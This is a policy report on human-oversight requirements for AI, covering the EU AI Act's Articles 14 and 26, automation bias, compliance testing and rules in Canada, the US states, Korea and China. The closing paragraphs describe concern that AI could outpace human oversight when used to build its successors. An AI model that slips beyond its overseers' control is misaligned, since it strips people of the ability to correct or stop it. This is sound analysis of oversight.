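The bank's loan program shows how much the meanings had changed. If the loan officer can step into any case but the program decides whenever she does nothing, she is in the loop by the expert group's definition and on the loop by the older one. The group's third term covers the managers who decide whether the bank should use such a program at all. This addition matters because a loan officer cannot correct a decision to buy the wrong system, however carefully she reviews each case.

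The expert group considered keeping a human in the loop, with intervention possible in every decision cycle, often impossible or undesirable. It allowed a system to have less human oversight if it had more testing and stricter governance to make up for it. An engineer could object that oversight exists to handle situations nobody anticipated, which tests don't cover.

### The White Paper of 2020

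The guidelines were voluntary. In February 2020 the Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* took up the seven requirements and proposed making human oversight a legal duty for high-risk uses. Griesel and Matschak set out its four sample measures, and the White Paper illustrated each with a case:

- a person must approve the output before it takes effect, as when an authority refuses social security benefits;
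- the output takes effect at once but a person can review it afterwards, as when a bank refuses a credit card;
- a person can monitor the system and intervene or switch it off, for example with a stop button in a driverless car;
- designers build in limits, so that the car stops by itself when poor visibility makes its sensors unreliable.

The last measure broadens the idea of human oversight considerably, because the person chooses the limit in advance, as a broker does with a trading cap. The first two measures also show that the Commission weighed consequences, since losing benefits can leave someone unable to pay for food or rent. Later review of credit decisions has the same weakness as human intervention on request under Article 22.

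Griesel and Matschak observe that the intensity of oversight was meant to depend on a system's purpose and effects, but that all four measures are fairly intrusive. They say this is because the White Paper would have applied the measures only to systems already classed as high-risk.

### The OECD and UNESCO texts

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles in May 2019, six weeks after the EU's guidelines. Under these principles, AI systems should have safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", suited to the context. The following month, the G20 countries, which include China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's. Human determination is a weaker requirement than oversight, because an organisation can leave the final decision to people without having anyone monitor the system.

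In May 2024 the OECD replaced those words with "human agency and oversight", the heading of the EU group's first requirement. It also added that people must be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The European Commission takes part in the OECD's work, so its officials knew both texts. Because the wording matches, the OECD probably borrowed the phrase, though by then it was common in policy documents and could have come from a different one.

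UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. Its 193 member states, which did not then include the United States, agreed that it must always be possible to attribute responsibility for an AI system to a person or an existing legal entity. They extended oversight beyond individuals to "inclusive public oversight". Under the Recommendation, people may choose to hand over control in limited contexts, but as a rule "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". The qualifier "as a rule" and the Recommendation's non-binding status may help to explain why Russia could accept it while opposing a weapons treaty.

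### Did the engineers' findings travel too?

The vocabulary of these texts is older than AI policy. *Human Control over Automation* (Koulu 2020) traces the human in the loop to American research on aviation safety after the Second World War, including Fitts's list. Koulu cites the historian David Mindell, who found that NASA kept the Apollo astronauts visibly in the loop partly out of engineering philosophy and partly for political reasons, to present a skilled American hero in contrast to the supposedly over-automated Soviets.

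There is much less evidence that policymakers borrowed the research as well as the terms. The 2012 weapons directive requires displays that trained operators readily understand, feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Human-factors engineers would have recommended much the same, and some probably did, but the directive's reference list contains only other Defense Department documents. Policymakers probably borrowed from aviation or industry when writing the weapons rules, but this is not documented.

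Koulu goes further about the EU's guidelines, arguing that the policy documents do not reflect the research at all. According to Koulu, they contrast people with machines, much as Fitts's list did, and assume that a human overseer protects those affected, despite decades of findings on boredom, automation bias and lost skill. This is slightly too harsh on the expert group, whose checklist included a question about whether developers had taken precautions against overreliance on the system. However, the checklist did not specify how much time, training or practice an overseer needs.

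Koulu considers two explanations. Policymakers may have believed that oversight works better than it does, or they may have wanted it for another purpose, such as making automated decisions legitimate in the eyes of the public. There is some evidence for both. The ethics advisers of 2018 valued human control mainly because somebody would then be morally responsible, while the White Paper's stop button is meant to prevent a crash. A principle that serves both purposes attracts wide agreement. Koulu warned that once the law had built rights and duties on human control, it would become harder to question whether it works. A year later, in April 2021, the Commission proposed the AI Act.

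## What does the EU AI Act require of human overseers?

The EU AI Act places no duties on overseers personally. The provider, which develops or markets an AI system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The deployer, which uses the system, must assign capable people to oversee it. If an overseer lets a harmful decision through, the Act holds the provider and the deployer responsible, each for its own part.

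The duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) reports the European Commission's estimate that these make up 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and assessing credit (European Commission, *AI Act*). A system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a surgical robot.

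### From the proposal to the final text

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 already contained most of what became Article 14, including the reference to automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier found little in the legislative history to explain why the drafters named this bias, but they quote a Parliament opinion that warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgement and that a human in the loop is not always a feasible remedy. The opinion also called for safe design and training. The final recitals do not repeat its explanation.

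The Council agreed on its version of the Act in December 2022, and the Parliament adopted its amendments in June 2023. They disagreed more about how much to expect of human oversight than about whether to require it.

| Issue | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer's understanding of the system's limits | "Fully" understand | Understand | "Sufficiently" understand the relevant ones | "Properly" understand the relevant ones |
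| Stopping the system | Stop button or similar | Same | Halt in a safe state, unless interference adds risk or harms performance | Halt in a safe state |
| Remote biometric identification | Two people confirm each match | Two people confirm separately, with an exemption for police and migration authorities | Two competent, trained people with authority | Both sets of changes |
| Staff who oversee | Left to the user | Competence, training and authority | Competence, training and resources | Competence, training, authority and support |

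Nobody could "fully" understand a large neural network, since even its developers cannot explain all of its behaviour. The final wording is more realistic but harder to enforce, because a provider can argue about which limitations are relevant. The Council also added that the overseer's abilities need only be proportionate to the circumstances.

The Parliament wanted Article 14 to require that overseers have enough AI literacy, support and authority. Negotiators put most of this into Article 26, which binds deployers. They dropped the Parliament's demand that oversight allow a thorough investigation after an incident, although the Act's record-keeping rules serve a similar purpose.

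The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Parliament and Council amended much of it in July 2026 but did not change the wording of Article 14, as the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* shows.

### What the provider must build

Article 14 is mainly a design rule. The provider must build the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, though the Act does not define "effectively". Even excellent staff cannot oversee a program that sends out decisions without letting anyone see or change them.

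Human oversight aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. It is therefore partly a back-up, like the emergency stop in machinery law. Oversight must also address misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. For example, if the instructions advise against rejecting everyone below a certain score, the provider should still expect some busy customers to do it.

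Oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of a recruitment program could design it to hide its score until the recruiter has written down a first opinion, or could instruct the deployer to have a second recruiter read a sample of the rejected applications.

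The provider must supply the system in a way that gives overseers these abilities, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, monitor it and deal with anomalies;
- to remain aware of automation bias;
- to interpret its output correctly;
- to decide not to use it in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- to intervene in its operation or stop it in a safe state.

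Most of Article 14's requirements for human oversight concern knowledge and power to act, two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. Awareness of automation bias may help with the third, self-control, but the article contains nothing about the fourth, the overseer's intentions. A provider could therefore comply fully and still sell the system to an employer that, like the managers of Australia's Robodebt scheme, rewards fast approvals.

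Article 14 generally allows a system to act without a human in the loop if that is appropriate to its risks and people can monitor it, reverse its output and stop it.

### Two people for a biometric match

The exception is remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people from a distance, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database. Here the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have each verified it, which makes this requirement a gate in Baum and Laux's terms.

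Suppose each checker wrongly confirms one false match in five. If they judge independently, both will confirm only one in 25. If the second checker sees the first one's approval and trusts it, the rate stays near one in five. The benefit therefore depends on the two people checking "separately", a word the Council added. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council (2024) allow one of the two to be the person operating the system, and accept that automatic logs of both checks may be enough. Such logs can show that two people confirmed a match at different times, but they are weak evidence that the two judged it independently.

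EU or national law can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person rule if it considers the rule disproportionate. Authorities in these areas are likely to be among the main users of the systems the rule covers, and a mistaken match can lead to an arrest, so a broad national exemption would remove the check where people may need it most.

### What the deployer must do

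Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, but remains free to organise its own staff and resources to carry out the oversight measures.

Article 26 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024) also gives deployers duties that support the overseer's work. They must monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers must inform people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them.

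The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened a more general training duty. Article 4 had required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. They now need only take measures to support AI literacy, and do not have to guarantee any individual's level. Article 26 sets a higher standard for overseers, whose competence and training must be adequate for the job.

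### Example: a tool that screens CVs

Suppose a software company (the provider) sells a tool that scores job applications. A supermarket chain (the deployer) uses it for 1,000 applicants, and the tool recommends interviewing 100 and rejecting 900. The Act exempts some Annex III systems from high-risk status if they pose no significant risk, but never those that profile people. This tool profiles applicants, so it is high-risk. The table shows one reasonable way to meet the oversight duties.

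| Ability | What the software company does | What the employer does |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Reports which jobs and languages it tested, with error rates | Assigns recruiters who know the jobs, and trains them on the tool |
| Awareness of automation bias | Tests whether recruiters follow wrong scores, and changes the screen if they do | Explains the bias and allows time to read the CVs |
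| Interpretation | Shows what lowered a score | Has recruiters check that reason against the CV |
| Overriding | Adds a control that restores a rejected applicant | Lets recruiters use it without asking a manager |
| Stopping | Keeps applications in a queue when the tool halts | Decides who may halt it and what happens to the queue |

The software company must also document the system, declare that it complies with the Act, attach the CE mark and register the system in an EU database. For a recruitment tool, the company assesses compliance itself, without an outside body. The employer can take on all of these duties if it builds an AI agent to sift CVs or uses a general-purpose chatbot to do so, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). A personnel department that writes its own screening instructions for a chatbot could therefore become a provider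 without meaning to.

Training certificates, a manual and a working override button would show that recruiters have the means to oversee the tool, but not that they catch its mistakes. To test this, the employer could ask experienced recruiters to judge a set of old applications without seeing the tool's scores, and treat their agreed judgements as the standard. Other recruiters would use the tool to review the same applications, including some it had wrongly rejected. The employer would count how many wrong rejections they caught and how many sound recommendations they overturned, and compare the results with those of the tool working alone.

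A second test would measure automation bias more directly. Two groups of recruiters would review the same CVs, with the tool's recommendations reversed for one group. Suppose recruiters invite 70 percent of applicants when the tool labels them "interview", but 20 percent of the same applicants when it labels them "reject". Not all of that 50-point difference is bias, since an accurate tool deserves some weight, but it would be hard to justify if the CVs plainly contradicted the labels.

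Logs from daily use can reveal obvious failures, such as a recruiter confirming 900 rejections in half an hour, an average of two seconds each. A low override rate by itself shows very little, because it could mean either that the tool is good or that recruiters have stopped checking. The employer could also interview a few rejected applicants chosen at random, to find good candidates that both the tool and the recruiter had missed.

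Fairness is harder to test because the standard may be in dispute. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. If the tool selects four of ten men and three of ten women, the women's rate is only 75 percent of the men's, and an overseer must decide whether this is unfair. With so few applicants, the gap could easily be due to chance, since selecting one more woman would make the rates equal. If the tool selected 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, chance would be an unlikely explanation, but the employer would still have to find out whether the difference had a legitimate cause. The overseer cannot rely on the provider's threshold to decide, because EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed ratio.

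### How this differs from Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee the system effectively, whoever makes the individual decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR instead concerns whether a person really took part in a particular decision, so an employer can comply with one article but not the other.

If the tool sends all 900 rejections by itself while a recruiter watches for problems and can reverse them, this might satisfy the AI Act. Each rejection would probably still be a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, so the employer would need to show that one of the exceptions applies. If the recruiter instead reads every CV carefully and makes up her own mind, Article 22 does not apply. The software company would still breach Article 14 of the AI Act if its tool gave her only a number she had no way to interpret.

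A token reviewer is also less useful for avoiding the AI Act than for avoiding Article 22 of the GDPR. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change what the system is for. The law firm describes oversight instead as a condition for complying with the high-risk rules.

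Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap in one of the Act's exemptions from high-risk status. It covers some systems that analyse earlier human decisions and are not meant to replace or influence them without proper human review. A reviewer may still defer to such a system, but the Act's clause on automation bias does not apply to it, because that clause covers only high-risk systems. The provider decides whether the exemption applies and does not need an authority's prior approval.

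They also argue that complying with Articles 14 and 26 does not settle the question under Article 22. After the *SCHUFA* judgment, a court may look at how strongly the final decision draws on the score. The supermarket chain could train its recruiters well and still lose in court if they nearly always follow the tool. The test with reversed recommendations would be useful evidence under both laws.

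### Is awareness of automation bias enough?

Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the Act mainly for requiring providers to enable awareness of automation bias without regulating its causes. Those causes include tiredness, heavy workloads, complicated tasks, poor training and badly designed screens. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls most of the rest. But Article 14 addresses the provider, and Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, does not mention automation bias.

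Skitka's experiments give this criticism some support, because teaching participants about automation bias did not reduce their errors of omission. A recruiter who knows about the bias may check a strange recommendation more closely but still never open the file of a good applicant whom the tool ranked at the bottom.

One reply is that Article 14 requires more than awareness. Its first paragraph requires that people be able to oversee the system *effectively*, so a provider whose customers routinely approve wrong outputs could breach the article even if every screen carried a warning. Laux and Ruschemeier themselves read the article this way. They also think that deployers' duty to provide competence, training and support plausibly includes dealing with the causes of automation bias that deployers control, such as workload.

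Another reply is that the science is too unsettled to write into a statute. A fixed limit on files per hour might suit recruiters but make no sense for radiologists, and Parliament would struggle to revise it whenever new research appeared. Laux and Ruschemeier accept much of this. They want technical standards to refer to the current state of research instead, so that providers have to keep up with it.

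The Act looks better in light of these replies than it does from its clause on awareness alone, but the replies depend on courts and regulators reading other general wording generously. Until that happens, the least demanding interpretation is that a provider need only put a paragraph about automation bias in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a mere notification requirement.

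The Act mentions automation bias but not its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than they are. A provider worried about complying with Article 14 might design a tool that encourages recruiters to overrule it too often, which could lead them to reject applicants wrongly. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this risk because they preferred human errors to errors that shift power to machines.

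### The difficulty of testing compliance

Providers who breach Article 14 and deployers who breach Article 26 risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. A breach may be hard to prove, because an overseer's awareness is a state of mind and a single bad decision rarely shows what caused it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the working conditions, the instructions and the times recorded for each decision.

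Inspectors would prefer a test they can apply before harm occurs. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with experiments. An inspector could use a checklist to check whether the overseer received training, was told about automation bias and has a stop button. A checklist is cheap and the same for every company, but a company could tick every box without its overseers catching any faulty outputs. In an experiment, overseers would work with the system for a set period while researchers counted how many faulty outputs they noticed and corrected.

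An experiment needs many cases to measure precisely how often a recruiter catches errors. If a recruiter catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 60 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 percent. Catching 120 of 200 would narrow the range to roughly 53 to 67 percent. If errors in the test are as rare as in real work, say one in 25 files, 200 errors require 5,000 files, which would take about 83 hours to review at a minute each. Researchers could save time by planting errors more densely, but people notice common errors more easily than rare ones, so the test would overstate how many errors recruiters catch in real work.

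The answer may also change after a software update or when new staff arrive, and Langer and colleagues note that nobody has settled how often to repeat a test. They suggest combining the methods, such as adding an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. This seems workable for the CV tool if the software company runs one large experiment for all its customers. Each employer could then check its own logs and occasionally plant a few errors. Small employers would avoid the cost of a full study, but the software company's results would be weak evidence about an employer whose recruiters had half as much time per file.

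Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant. A company could also defend its choices afterwards as the best available. That would be harder for an employer that had set a target before using the tool, such as catching at least half of the wrong rejections, because others could compare the result with the target.

### The postponement of 2026

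The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for product-related systems, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, part of the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including CV screening, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Parliament and the Council attributed the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

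Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model if at least one was lawfully on the market or in service before that date. If the software company first sells its CV tool in November 2027, it can sell the same version to new customers in 2029 without meeting Article 14, and those customers would have no duties under Article 26 for that tool. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

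The exemption is practical because rebuilding old systems can be expensive, but it may discourage improvement. A provider that significantly redesigns an old tool to make it easier to oversee could bring it under all of the high-risk rules. Software companies update their products often, so the exemption's effect will depend heavily on which updates count as significant.

The 2026 regulation also exempted machinery from the Act's direct requirements. The Commission must add equivalent requirements, including on oversight, to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission may limit the application of Article 14 where existing product law gives at least equal protection.

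### Standards and guidance on oversight

Companies will probably look to technical standards for most of the detail. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the EU's Official Journal lists it, authorities presume that a system built to it meets the requirements it covers. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). That October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional and temporary measure, which lets AI standards skip the final vote if they do well in public consultation.

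On 14 October 2026, EN 18286 became the first standard to gain legal effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers how a provider manages quality across its organisation. A week later, European Parliament Research reported that the other standards were still under development.

Human oversight was originally going to share a standard with logging and transparency, but it now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. The German standards institute (DIN) published the draft in August 2026 in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and opened it to public comment until 7 October. The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring. It has sections on how quickly people must react, on overload, and on cases where real-time intervention is technically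 infeasible. For biometric systems, it covers the independence and competence of the reviewers.

The draft standard also treats testing for automation bias separately from awareness of it, as the contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows. If the final standard keeps a demanding test, it will answer part of Laux and Ruschemeier's criticism, because the provider would have to measure whether people defer to the system too much rather than rely on a warning alone.

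Official guidance is also unfinished. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a *Human oversight guideline* (2025) with practical recommendations to use until the European standards are ready. In May 2026 the Commission consulted on draft guidelines about which systems are high-risk, and guidelines on the obligations are to follow, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The 2026 amendments require the later guidelines to cover Article 26 as well as Article 14, so they should address the employer's role. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

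## What have governments outside the EU required?

Governments outside the EU have written few rules on how companies must design AI systems so that people can oversee them, which is the main concern of Article 14 of the AI Act. More often, they reserve certain decisions for a person or let people ask for human review when a program turns them down. Some also tell organisations to arrange supervision but let them decide most of the details.

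### Decisions that a person must make

Canada's federal government uses a points score to determine whether a person must make a decision. In 2019 the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets administrative rules for federal departments, introduced its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The directive requires a department to complete a questionnaire before it uses a system to make or support decisions about its clients. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the May 2026 version, which has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. The table combines its score bands with the requirements in the 2023 edition of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

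| Level | Share of maximum score | Likely effects | Who makes the final decision | Staff training | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Slight, brief, reversible | The system may | None | None |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term | The system may | Documentation | None |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse | A person | Documentation and courses | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible | A person | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion | Treasury Board |

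*Law at the Speed of AI*, a legal survey from November 2026, gives the same rule for the top two levels. It adds that the directive may cover AI agents, because the directive applies to any system that assists or replaces human judgement.

The Treasury Board amended the directive in June 2025, partly to improve testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The consultation draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), still required a human decision at Levels III and IV. It also proposed that departments record every human override and use the records to find faults.

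The Employment Insurance programme, which pays people who have lost their jobs, shows how the levels work. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* explains that when new information shows a claimant's benefit was wrong, officials recalculate it and make up any underpayment. The department uses machine learning to reduce the number of recalculations its officers have to do. The system scored 30 points in the department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which put it at Level I, so no person has to make the decision. An officer recalculates the benefit if the claimant inquires. Staff also check random cases by hand, which matters because claimants who do not know they are underpaid have no reason to inquire.

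If the department wanted a program to refuse new claims as well, the project would score more points for its economic effects, because a refusal can leave someone without an income. A score of 95 out of 169 points, or 56 percent, would put it at Level III. The program could then recommend a refusal, but an officer would have to make the final decision.

The department might still avoid that requirement. The questionnaire also awards up to 77 points for precautions such as consulting experts, checking data and keeping audit trails. If a department earns at least 80 percent of these points, its risk score is cut by 15 percent. The 95 points would become about 81, or 48 percent of the maximum. That would put the program at Level II, where it could refuse claims by itself.

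This resembles the trade-off in the EU expert group's 2019 guidelines, which accepted less human oversight in return for more testing. It is defensible if the precautions prevent the errors an officer would have caught. However, departments score themselves, and the instructions tell them to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they do not know the right one. A department that has not studied the effects of a refusal could therefore get a lower score than one that has. Outside experts must review systems from Level II upwards, which should catch some of the scores that are too low. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of AI systems, notes that the effectiveness of impact assessments depends on institutions' incentives and on how institutions carry out the assessments.

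The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive covers systems that only assist an officer, even if the officer makes the final decision, so a department cannot avoid it by adding a token reviewer. This matters for tools like the one Veterans Affairs Canada uses to summarise disability claims. People decide the claims, but a summary that left out an important medical report could mislead them.

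*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) places the Canadian rule among policies that rely on officials' discretion to override an algorithm. This reliance is a common weakness, and it affects the human decision at Levels III and IV. The rule's 2023 edition requires training but sets no minimum time for each case and no test of whether officers catch errors.

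The directive is an administrative instruction rather than a statute. It binds most federal institutions but not banks or other private companies. A federal bill that would have regulated AI in the private sector lapsed in January 2025.

A Washington State statute, *RCW 43.386.030* (2020), requires state and local agencies to ensure "meaningful human review" when they use facial recognition for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, for instance on housing, jobs or criminal justice. According to Akin Gump's *Washington Passes Landmark Facial Recognition Law*, the reviewer must be trained in the technology's capabilities and limits and have the authority to change the decision. The section does not specify whether the review must come before the decision takes effect. Quartz pointed out that an agency could use facial recognition to deny someone basic services as long as a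 trained person had the power to overturn the result.

Some rules reserve decisions for members of a profession. Since January 2025, California has allowed health insurers to refuse care as medically unnecessary only if a doctor or another qualified health professional makes the decision. China's Supreme People's Court instructed courts in December 2022 that AI may assist judges but never decide a case. Such rules make it easier to establish who was qualified to decide. Professionals who approve results without reading them may risk their licence or career, but the rules do not guarantee them enough time to read the file.

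### Human review for the person affected

Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. The Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. It would also have let people appeal an adverse decision, with human review where technically feasible. The state postponed the Act from February to June 2026, and after a federal lawsuit the attorney general promised not to enforce it while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the repeal to complaints from industry and the federal government.

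The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it. The new Act covers decisions on education, jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care and essential public services, with exemptions for many health-care bodies and insurers. If a program materially influenced a decision that went against someone, the company or agency has thirty days to explain the program's role. The person can then ask for "meaningful human review", which must meet several conditions. The reviewer must:

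- have authority to approve, change or override the decision;
- have training for the review;
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- know the program's purpose, limitations and types of input, and the main factors behind its output;
- not default to that output.

For a rejected loan applicant, primary evidence would probably include payslips and bank statements. A reviewer who only looked at the score again would fail the test. The last condition addresses automation bias more directly than the AI Act's clause on awareness, but it will be hard to enforce against a reviewer who reads the evidence and still trusts the score too much.

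Companies must offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people a year, 5 percent of them ask for a review, and each review takes half an hour. The reviews would take 250 hours a year, which the lender could hardly call unreasonable. Reviewing every refusal would take 5,000 hours, so the workload is manageable only because the other 9,500 people do not ask.

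Colorado has also provided little for enforcement. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act's requirements, and until 2030 companies usually get sixty days to correct a violation first. The legislature gave the state's legal department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need two-fifths of a full-time post.

California regulates automated decisions through its privacy law. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decision-making technology. Those rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making about credit, housing, education, employment or health care. A business generally has to let people opt out unless it lets them appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. Some systems for hiring, admissions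 and allocating work are also exempt from the opt-out if they work as intended and do not discriminate unlawfully.

The California rules do not apply to a decision with enough human involvement. For the involvement to be enough, the person deciding must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. An earlier draft would also have covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, but the agency dropped those words in 2025. The final GDPR similarly left out the word "predominantly", which the European Parliament had wanted.

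If the bank's loan officer understands the score, studies it with the rest of the file and makes up her own mind, California's rules on automated decisions do not apply. Colorado's rules still apply if the score affected the outcome and was more than a trivial factor. A rejected applicant there can get an explanation and request a second review, even though a person made the original decision. Colorado therefore gives applicants more protection when an officer takes part in the decision but trusts the program too much.

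Other privacy laws focus on decisions made without a person. Since September 2023, businesses in Quebec have had to let people present their views to a staff member who can review a fully automated decision. South Korea lets people refuse some fully automated decisions that seriously affect them, and the organisation can respond by having a person redo the decision. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 gives people a similar right, but its text does not specify that a person must then decide. These laws are binding statutes, as is Britain's reformed data protection law.

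### Duties to arrange oversight

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, comes closer to the EU's approach. Businesses that provide "high-impact" AI, or products and services using it, must have people manage and supervise it. They must also have a risk-management plan, protect users and keep records of their safety measures. High-impact uses include medical care, nuclear facilities, loan decisions and hiring. The Act gives much less detail than Article 14 on what the supervisor must be able to do.

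The Korean duty is binding, but the penalties are small. The science ministry can order a business to correct a violation, and a business that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Korean civil society groups objected that the "users" whom the law protects are often the hospitals and banks that use AI, not their patients and customers. They also saw a loophole in exemptions for systems with human involvement, which would bring back the problem of the token reviewer.

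In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget, which directs how federal agencies operate, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. The memorandum classes AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees the decision. Agencies had one year to put minimum safeguards in place for such systems or stop using them. The safeguards include testing before use, training for operators, suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm.

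The memorandum also requires timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". It replaced 2024 guidance that had required agencies to let people opt out of some AI decisions in favour of a human alternative where practicable, and it dropped the opt-out. The memorandum binds agencies but not private companies. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system, for instance if the safeguard would unacceptably impede critical operations.

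China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require human intervention partly to make the algorithms follow the state's content policy, a different purpose from protecting users against unfair decisions. Services that recommend news or videos must have mechanisms for people to intervene and must promote content that fits "mainstream values" in prominent places such as home pages and lists of popular searches. China's ethical norms for AI, published in 2021, are broader but not binding. They call for people to be able to stop an AI system at any time and for AI to remain under human control.

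### International commitments

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, which non-member countries may also join. The European Commission calls it the first international agreement on AI. The convention requires "adequate" oversight suited to the context and risks, and effective procedural safeguards where AI significantly affects human rights. It does not specify that a person must provide the oversight. Its explanatory report, which is not binding, gives human review before or after a decision as an example.

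A state that signs the convention is not bound by it until it also ratifies it. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members. The Council of the European Union's *Décision du Conseil relative à la conclusion, au nom de l'Union européenne* (2025) was a draft decision for the EU to ratify it. A state that is bound must apply the convention to public authorities and those acting for them, but can choose other suitable measures for the rest of the private sector. The convention does not cover national defence.

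On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed that the G20 countries adopt a "Manchester Compact" based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. The announcement, 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, sets out four aims. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how they manage those risks, and AI should benefit the public.

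Most of the national rules concern systems that make decisions about people, such as claimants or loan applicants. Burnham was also worried about AI companies using AI to build its successors with little human involvement. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a letter in which Britain's AI Security Institute found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The institute was "highly uncertain", but thought AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. A right to appeal a refused loan would not help with that, because somebody would need to monitor the development process and have the power to stop it.

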